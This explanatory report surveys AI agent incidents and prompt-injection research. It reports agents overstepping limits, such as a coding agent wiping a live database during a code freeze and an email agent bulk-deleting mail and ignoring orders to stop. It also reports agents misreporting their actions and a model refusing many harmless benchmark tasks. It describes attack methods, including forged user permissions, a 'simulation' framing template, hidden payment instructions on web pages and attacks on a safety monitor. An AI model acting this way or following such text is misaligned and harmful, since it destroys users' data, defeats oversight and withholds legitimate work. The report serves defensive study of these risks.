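Language models did most of the collecting. They found 253 incidents in six rounds of web searches, and other models checked each one against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a researcher's disclosure. The checking models confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and another 76 after correcting a detail such as a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

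After screening, 199 incidents remained, including 89 demonstrations and 72 cases of harm in the wild. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the demonstrations but only 2 of the cases of harm, 62 of which had no attacker. Wang and colleagues don't name the two injection cases. The obvious candidates are the theft of Cline's publishing key and the transfer from Grok's wallet. If those are the two, injection is very likely but unconfirmed in one of them.

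A report of an incident normally blames something, such as a database that an agent's tests shared with the live website. Wang and colleagues treat this as a claim about cause and effect, and test it by comparing each rebuilt incident with its matched control, the version meant to lack only the blamed hazard. A model attempts the same task several times in both, and ordinary code then inspects the files, payments or sent mail to decide whether the harm occurred. The researchers don't rely on the model's own account, because agents often misreport what they have done. The effect of the hazard on a model is the difference between two probabilities:

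P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed)

If a model did as much harm without the hazard as with it, the report probably blamed the wrong thing.

The researchers built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents. Five recent models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could complete 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of its sessions on those, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five.

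These figures don't measure the chance of harm in ordinary use, because every session starts in a situation where an agent has already gone wrong once. The totals are more reliable than the verdicts on single incidents. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records alone, the overall rate of harm was almost the same (11 of 30 sessions, compared with 11 of 33 in the originals), but the two versions agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents.

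### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The user had told the agent many times to make no changes without permission. In a reconstruction of this incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a small application. Running the project's tests is a sensible way to check the fix, but these tests use the live database, so running them wipes 1,206 live records. The five models together wiped the records in about half of their sessions, though one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, never did so in 60 repeated sessions. When the project's tests used a temporary database instead, the records stayed intact in all 15 sessions.

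Another agent, running on OpenClaw, was working on the mailbox of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is AI agent safety. Fortune (2026) reported that she had told it not to act without her approval, but it began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored her instructions to stop. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent had lost the instruction to wait for approval when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space. It deleted more than 200 emails.

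Neither agent had read any hostile text. To look for causes, Wang and colleagues returned to the harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again with one thing changed, such as the wording of the task. In 118 sessions, at least one change removed most of the harm. In 94 of those, either the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard.

The table gives the share of sessions with harm for three groups of replications.

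| Model | Prompt injection (43 replications) | No attacker (48) | Malicious or altered component (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 26% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7% | 20% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9% | 24% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 29% | 67% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions, but it caused harm in about a quarter of the sessions without an attacker. A model trained to distrust text from third parties can still cause harm by running the wrong command for its user.

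All five models did worst with components, the skills and connectors that users install. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. This fits the record of attacks on OpenClaw users, in which criminals had much more success with skills than with hostile messages.

An honest request can also lead an agent to exceed its permissions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for both an internal job that the agent's owner had authorised and a message to an outside contact that the owner had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the owner had said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of threads, and the other two never did.

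### A second catalogue with a different balance

Attackers appear much more often in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) than in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, where they were involved in 10 of 72 cases. The registry contains 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. In 336 of them, a system built on generative AI took the action in question, and 81 of those involved real harm. Adding up the published breakdown of the 81 gives 44 attacks in the wild, which is more than half, 34 failures with no adversary, and 3 disclosures or demonstrations that harmed somebody.

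Different inclusion rules probably explain much of the difference in the share of harm due to attackers. Wang and colleagues leave out incidents in which a malicious owner directed the agent. The registry lists misuse among its routes to harm, so it may include criminals who used their own agents. Its 44 attacks also include ones that used malicious components or ordinary software vulnerabilities rather than prompt injection.

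The two catalogues agree more closely on demonstrations. Across the whole registry, only 5 of 285 disclosures and research demonstrations harmed a real person or company. One of the five is very probably the Cline incident, because the record describes an exposed release token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised package. The registry files it under responsible disclosure, so a count of only its attacks in the wild would omit one of the best-documented cases.

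One researcher can also shift the totals. Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts measure what people publish and cannot be used as failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

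### Why so few thefts have come to light

Reporting habits explain part of the gap between 76 demonstrated injections and 2 harmful ones in the wild. A researcher who finds a way to steal data gains credit, and sometimes money, by publishing it, while a company that has lost data may prefer to keep quiet. Demonstrations are also nearly always attacks (88 of the 89 involved an adversary), because few researchers would publish a product accidentally deleting a folder as a security finding. The figure of 76 therefore mostly reflects what security researchers study.

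Some thefts have probably gone unnoticed, since an attacker can design one to look like a broken image. The demonstrated injections exposed data in 44 of 76 cases, but only 10 of the 72 incidents in the wild did. The most common harm in the wild was data loss, which is hard for owners to miss, with 32 cases. Agents that go wrong without an attacker also tend to leave traces. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and showed some deception. None of the agents in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

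The vendors' statements make it less likely that many attacks remain hidden. Microsoft, which runs Copilot on its own servers, reported no exploitation of EchoLeak or SearchLeak. It could have missed some attacks, but it was better placed than any customer to find them.

Timely repairs must have prevented some attacks, since Microsoft and Superhuman closed their main flaws before the public heard of them. But repairs can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic learned in October 2025 of the upload route that Cowork still had in January, and no victim appears to have come forward. In Cline's case, someone used Khan's test before he published his findings.

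It is also possible that few attackers have tried. Researchers can get some idea of how many have by searching public web pages for hostile text.

### Hostile text on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They reviewed the matches, many of which came from tutorials and articles about the subject, and found 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in every million.

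The sites' own operators had placed about 81% of them, often to stop AI companies from reusing their text, to detect bots, or to make a crawler produce useless output. Visitors' comments, the route Brave used against Comet, accounted for 220. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387, of which only 13 were meant to extract data. Nine of those targeted a model's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets.

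Thirteen is a very small number, but the search could find only stock phrases. Khan's issue title and the email from "Dan" would not have matched any of them, and a web archive contains no private mail. The result is good evidence that crude attempts at data theft were rare on public pages in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how common carefully written messages to chosen victims were.

Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. Small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs, and closed models did so in 0.6% (5 of 800). Six times, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models had no tools for acting on the text, so the figures measure only whether the injections changed their answers.

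In the summer of 2026, the security company Zscaler found pages with a clearer criminal purpose. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation page for a Python library. Its creator had packed the page with search terms so that agents looking for help would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error and gave instructions for paying by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked ten GitHub repositories to this and similar sites.

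Zscaler tested the page with an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it with 26 models. The test used no real money and set no spending limit. Four models paid: two older Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low price may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker said that payments of $1 to $5 would avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people typically give agents.

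Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that these came from earlier schemes. Card payments can't be ruled out, because they would not appear on the public ledger. Even a cryptocurrency payment of the right amount could have come from a person, because the page offered human visitors the same options. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless states that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support that, and a count based on such entries would include unconfirmed victims.

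Other attempts besides these pages include the Moltbook post meant to empty agents' wallets and hackerbot-claw's four injections, all four of which Claude refused. Few attempts and frequent failure both seem to contribute to the low number of known victims, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Published exploits against recent models

Twelve of Wang and colleagues' replications recreate published exploits against shipped products, including EchoLeak and the GitHub attack. The team tested each of the five models three times on each exploit, for a total of 180 sessions. Two sessions (1.1%) ended in harm.

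Some of that apparent resistance arose because the model never received the injected text, which reached it in only 108 of the 166 sessions with logs. The researchers reran eight of the exploits after restoring missing product details or giving the agents more time. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, reproduced five, while the five recent models each reproduced between none and four.

Recent models seem to resist these exploits better than older ones. To check whether models recognised the incidents, Wang and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication. The models named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases, so they were probably not recalling the news stories, but a model could still recognise a familiar style of attack without knowing where it came from.

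In any case, the exploits were fixed texts, written for earlier models. A real attacker who failed with one would presumably write another.

### Attackers who can try again

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the competition that CAISI had summarised. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes, and 464 people took part. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent email. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They then wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or an advertisement. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user a final answer that concealed it.

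Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13. The success rate for each model stayed roughly constant throughout, so participants were still finding attacks that worked at the end. One template, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

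Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for attacks that have a single turn to succeed, because a real attacker rarely sees the victim's conversation or knows the exact action to request. This is a fair warning against treating 8.5% as the risk of reading an email. But a skilled attacker who didn't mind discovery could exceed the published rates, which average the results of beginners and experts and leave out attacks that did harm without concealing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

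Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. They targeted an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted all the injections in Wang and colleagues' main runs. The user had asked the assistant only for a summary, and the attacker tried to make it send a reply. Emails written in advance succeeded in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. The researchers then had a second model write the emails, giving it feedback after each failure and up to 15 tries in each of three runs. The second model's success rate was 96.7%.

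The most common method was to forge an earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The assistant then treated the permission as the user's own, although it came from the body of a stranger's email. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

This test favoured the attacker, who had the assistant's standing instructions. Those instructions allowed the assistant to act when the user had authorised it, so the attacker could exploit them by forging the user's permission. The harm was also small, an unauthorised reply rather than a stolen mailbox. The 96.7% figure therefore does not measure how often theft would succeed, but it does show that a model's record against fixed texts reveals little about its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

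### What a hundred attempts would achieve

Even an attack that rarely works can succeed through repetition, because sending another email costs almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 1.1% rate from the twelve exploits, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. The table compares this with the chances at the lowest and highest rates in the competition.

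| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1.1% (twelve exploits, five models) | 10% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row is weakly supported because it is based on only two successes. The 95% confidence interval for 2 in 180 is about 0.3% to 4.0%. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be anywhere from 26% to 98%.

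The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Only one of the twelve exploits caused harm in the main sessions, and it did so twice. Suppose, as an extreme case, that this exploit works 2 times in 15 and the other eleven never work. An attacker who picks one of the twelve at random and sends it 100 times then has about an 8% chance of success, because repetition helps only if they picked the one that works.

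The same dependence can also favour the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model in the competition, at rates from 44% to 81%. An attacker who has found an email that works doesn't need 100 attempts on the next victim, who may well use the same assistant.

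Attackers also change their text between attempts. At 0.67% per attempt, 45 independent tries would have about a 26% chance of at least one success. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker had at most 45 tries and reached 96.7%, so adaptation must have mattered far more than repetition. But many attempts can also alert the target, as happened with Fiu, the OpenClaw assistant that recognised a coordinated exercise after about 500 emails. The formula shows that a 1% success rate isn't reassuring, but it can't predict what would happen to a particular mailbox.

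### Whether better models could stop every attack

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that if an agent has to act on claims it can't check, it can't avoid every such attack without also refusing some legitimate requests. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The approval may be real, or an attacker may have invented it. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it will pay with the same probability, q. The attack then succeeds with probability q, and the agent wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other.

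The proof applies only where two such situations look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't establish that such pairs always exist. A signed approval or a call to the head of the department would let the agent tell the two situations apart, though each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make.

Many of the documented attacks also relied on instructions that legitimate documents hardly ever contain. The document in the Cowork demonstration, for example, told the assistant to upload the user's loan estimate to a stranger's account. A model could refuse every such instruction and almost never refuse a legitimate request. The email from "Dan" is closer to the argument, because the real Dan might have sent the same words. The sender's outside address still distinguished the attack from a real request, but it would not have if the attacker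 had taken over Dan's account.

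## Which safeguards stopped the attacks, and at what cost

Training, labels and filters help an assistant ignore a stranger's instructions. Limits on tools, recipients, destinations and spending restrict what it can do if it obeys them. A person can also approve important actions, and data-flow tracking can block actions that untrusted data has improperly influenced.

Wang and colleagues tested labels, limits, confirmation and data-flow tracking on the incidents they had rebuilt. They took these safeguards from the original reports or from vendors' fixes. The table shows how many sessions still ended in harm.

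| Model | Instructions or labels | Limits on tools | Confirmation by a simulated user | Data-flow tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 39 | 7 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0 of 39 | 3 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 3 of 42 | 6 of 154 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 of 39 | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10 of 39 | 5 of 144 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |

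Confirmation and data-flow tracking prevented all harm with every model. Labels worked worst with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow untrusted text more readily than the other three models. Tool limits allowed some harm with all five. Attacks adapted to a safeguard caused some of the harm that the safeguard had prevented.

The columns are only roughly comparable because each kind of safeguard ran on a different set of incidents, some of which had no attacker. The samples are also small, so finding no harm in 27 sessions is consistent with a true rate of harm of up to about 12%.

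### Training, labels and filters

Labels are easy to add because they don't require changing the model. The program that runs the model might put markers around every tool result, or repeat the owner's request after each one. Training changes the model, for example by rewarding it for following the user over instructions in outside text. A filter, like the classifier that EchoLeak got past, screens tool results before the assistant reads them.

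*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday chores, with 560 attack cases. Every task included at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in, so a defence that made the agent ignore all outside instructions would fail. The results below are for GPT-4o, an older model, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

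| Defence | How it works | Tasks finished without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters tool results | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters tool results | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool results | 0.0% | 0.9% |
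| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to put the user's request first | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Adjusts tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Sets limits from a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | Runs a fixed program and tracks data | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strictest filters stopped nearly all the attacks but also rejected helpful instructions, so the agent completed almost no tasks. With PromptGuard2, the agent worked normally when there was no attack, but task completion fell to 20.8% under attack because the filter discarded the whole tool result, including information the task needed. SecAlign had the best balance of security and task completion, but only 11.9% of the attacks had succeeded against the Llama model it was based on, so the security gain was small.

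Li and colleagues used one well-known attack text, which may make the defences look stronger than they are. They also told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, so their comparison leaves out human review.

Filters have particular trouble with messages that sound like ordinary business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause. For example, the sender claimed in only one of the two emails that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter told the emails apart about as well as guessing would, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

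In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, SecAlign's training also made the model more likely to reply to emails that claimed authority when the user had asked only for a summary. SecAlign replied to 88.2% of these emails, compared with 54.0% for the original Llama model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught the model to resist typical injection patterns without teaching it what the user had authorised. The test was harder than one with a plain order never to reply, because the assistant's standing instructions let it act on requests that matched company policy.

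A label can help much more if it describes the specific danger. Wang and colleagues followed each tool output with a note describing the hazard and its consequence, such as that running the tests would wipe the live database. On incidents that each model had repeatedly got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions with this note, and the other four models did so in 62% of sessions or fewer. With a neutral note of the same length, the models still caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. However, most of these incidents had no attacker, and someone has to know about a hazard to write the warning.

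### Limits on tools, recipients, destinations and spending

Ordinary software can check each tool call before it runs and block any whose tool, recipient, web address or amount breaks a rule, regardless of any justification in the model's output. The rule might be an allowlist of recipients, a token that covers one repository, or a spending cap.

Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has built itself, so it cannot write a secret into an address. Applying the same rule to images in a chat window would also have closed the route through which data left Copilot and Superhuman.

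In one incident that Wang and colleagues recreated, an attacker changed a tool's description after the user had approved the tool. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the program stored the approval under the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it instead compared a hash (a short fingerprint) of the description at every call.

The main difficulty is deciding in advance what a task will need. Tool Filter picks the tools before the agent starts, and in AgentDyn it often removed ones that became necessary later. Progent can revise its permissions, but it eventually blocked almost everything useful when used with AgentDyn's larger sets of tools.

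Agents with narrow jobs are much easier to safeguard. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who design agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks. The limits that Wang and colleagues tested were also specific to each incident. GPT-5.6-luna finished 57 of 120 sessions (48%) with these limits and 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence, so the limits did not obviously reduce its completion rate.

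### Confirmation by a person

Confirmation lets the owner consider facts that a fixed rule doesn't include, such as whether she owes a supplier money. According to AWS, an agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents pauses before it runs a chosen function. The application receives the function's name and proposed input values, then asks the user to answer yes or no.

The perfect score for confirmation in Wang and colleagues' tests came from a simulated user who approved only actions requested in the task. It indicates what confirmation can achieve with an ideal reviewer. A real person who is tired, hurried or careless, or who has already reviewed many requests that day, may approve actions that the simulated user would have rejected.

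Even so, confirmation appeared to greatly reduce the work one model completed. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 sessions (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence. Wang and colleagues think the agent probably stopped to wait for an answer, or the user declined a step that the task needed. The other four models finished 63% to 81% of their sessions with confirmation and 51% to 66% without a defence, though confirmation is unlikely to have improved their performance. The two sets of sessions covered different incidents, so neither the loss nor the gains can be attributed to confirmation alone.

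Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study of 1,053 paid testers who were not told which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

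The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. But the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. These figures make it plausible that people pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to hundreds of small ones. They don't prove that people review plans better, because most of the permission requests are probably harmless and a plan offers more to disagree with.

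### Data-flow tracking in CaMeL

Data-flow tracking can reduce the number of questions by limiting them to cases where untrusted data could affect something important. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems that label information as trusted or untrusted and track it through the agent's work. Some let the agent process untrusted data freely and block it only at dangerous points.

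The best-known design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks her assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
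2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text as untrusted. The planning model never sees this text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the recipient against the user's rules. It sends the message to a known, trusted address, but asks her to approve an unknown one.

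Suppose the email contains hostile instructions to collect her passwords. The program has no step for that, and the model that reads the email can't call any tools, so the assistant won't collect them. The instructions might still make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison had proposed a similar pair of models in 2023, but his design did not protect against this substitution. CaMeL would catch it in the fourth step if the user notices the wrong address when asked.

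CaMeL still requires human judgement, because somebody has to write and maintain the rules. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users could manage this. The design also doesn't ensure that outside text is true, so a hostile email can still corrupt a summary the user asks for.

### CaMeL's latest results

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues published the most recent tests in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). They adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They ran 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks with each model, first without CaMeL, then with every agent running it separately, and finally with an extended version that also protects messages between agents.

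| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks finished, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

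On average, CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all worked because the coordinating agent copied untrusted text into its request to another agent, which then treated that text as an instruction from its user. Bankrbot had similarly treated a stranger's words as authoritative when Grok repeated them. No attack succeeded against the extended version of CaMeL, which sends such data separately from the request so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads it.

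CaMeL reduced task completion much less for the stronger models. GPT-5.5 still finished 73.2% of tasks with ordinary CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 finished about half as many as it did without CaMeL. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, it finished 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

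Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected login page can change its plan, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. This matters little in AgentDojo, where Li and colleagues found that only 6 of 97 tasks require replanning. All of AgentDyn's tasks require it, and CaMeL finished none of them with any of four older models. The newer results are encouraging for tasks that the agent can plan in advance, but they don't show that stronger models solve the problem for open-ended tasks.

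Two papers on rival designs also report that CaMeL completed few tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL kept the agent safe but left the job unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent stopped after at most two tool calls. The set-up may explain part of the gap with the October results. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model must write code to handle results it hasn't seen.

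They also tested CaMeL without its rules about data, such as the check on Bob's address, so their figures measure only the protection from the fixed program. A complete installation might finish fewer tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that every attack failed in tests with those rules on, but task completion fell sharply. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model.

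One task in those tests asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the rules off, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, which gave an attacker control of the tools again. CaMeL's designers consider such cases outside its scope. The Cowork user who asked Claude to follow a hostile Skill made a very similar request.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, data-flow tracking interfered less with the assistant's work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27 sessions with it, although these sessions again covered different incidents from those run without a defence.

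### Whether partial protection is enough

Many vendors say their filters catch about 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep looking for one that gets through. A SQL injection defense that failed 1% of the time would be useless for the same reason. In June 2025 he advised people who combine tools themselves to avoid the lethal trifecta entirely, since no vendor can check every combination they might create.

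Willison's argument is strongest where an attacker can observe failures and try again, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's automated attacker did. Removing access to private data works however an attack is worded, even if the wording is new. Willison did welcome one new defence, CaMeL, because it relies on established security engineering instead of adding another model to detect attacks.

Meta takes a similar position in its Rule of Two. It still prefers ordinary software limits and human approval, but concedes that these don't suit some popular uses, such as background work in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents in those cases.

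The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code replaces most permission requests with an automated check. This mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. One scans what Claude reads and adds a warning to anything that resembles a prompt injection. The other is a model that checks Claude's riskier actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the web pages or files Claude has read, or Claude's own explanations. This prevents a hostile page from influencing the checker directly and a compromised assistant from persuading it to approve an action. If the checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in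 a session, a person has to take over.

Anthropic's best argument for auto mode is that users often review commands poorly or turn permission checks off. A less strict safeguard may therefore protect them better if they leave it on. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the study with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

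The check has a substantial error rate by Willison's standard. In an early evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The safety organisation Apollo Research later attacked an updated version, which missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on those attacks fell to 7%.

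Not every miss leads to a theft, because an injection also has to get past the model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the test could show almost no improvement.

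The same test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The extra layer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, but Willison would still reject the remaining rate. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the figures. The attacks were also fixed texts that Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older Claude model.

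The two sides partly use different standards. Anthropic compares its check with a developer who clicks "approve" without reading, and its evidence for that comparison is good. Willison asks whether a determined attacker can eventually get through, and none of these results rules that out. Anthropic says the early version was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on critical systems, and it still recommends such review for high-stakes changes to live systems. It has also added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, which includes sending code or secrets outside. This resembles Willison's advice to remove the means of sending data out, but it still depends on a model to recognise those actions.

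If the checker never receives outside text, a stranger can't get a forged permission from the user to it by email. This should help against the method that worked best for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. But the checker also doesn't receive a genuine approval from the head of a department, so an assistant that handles travel refunds would have to ask its owner about honest requests too.
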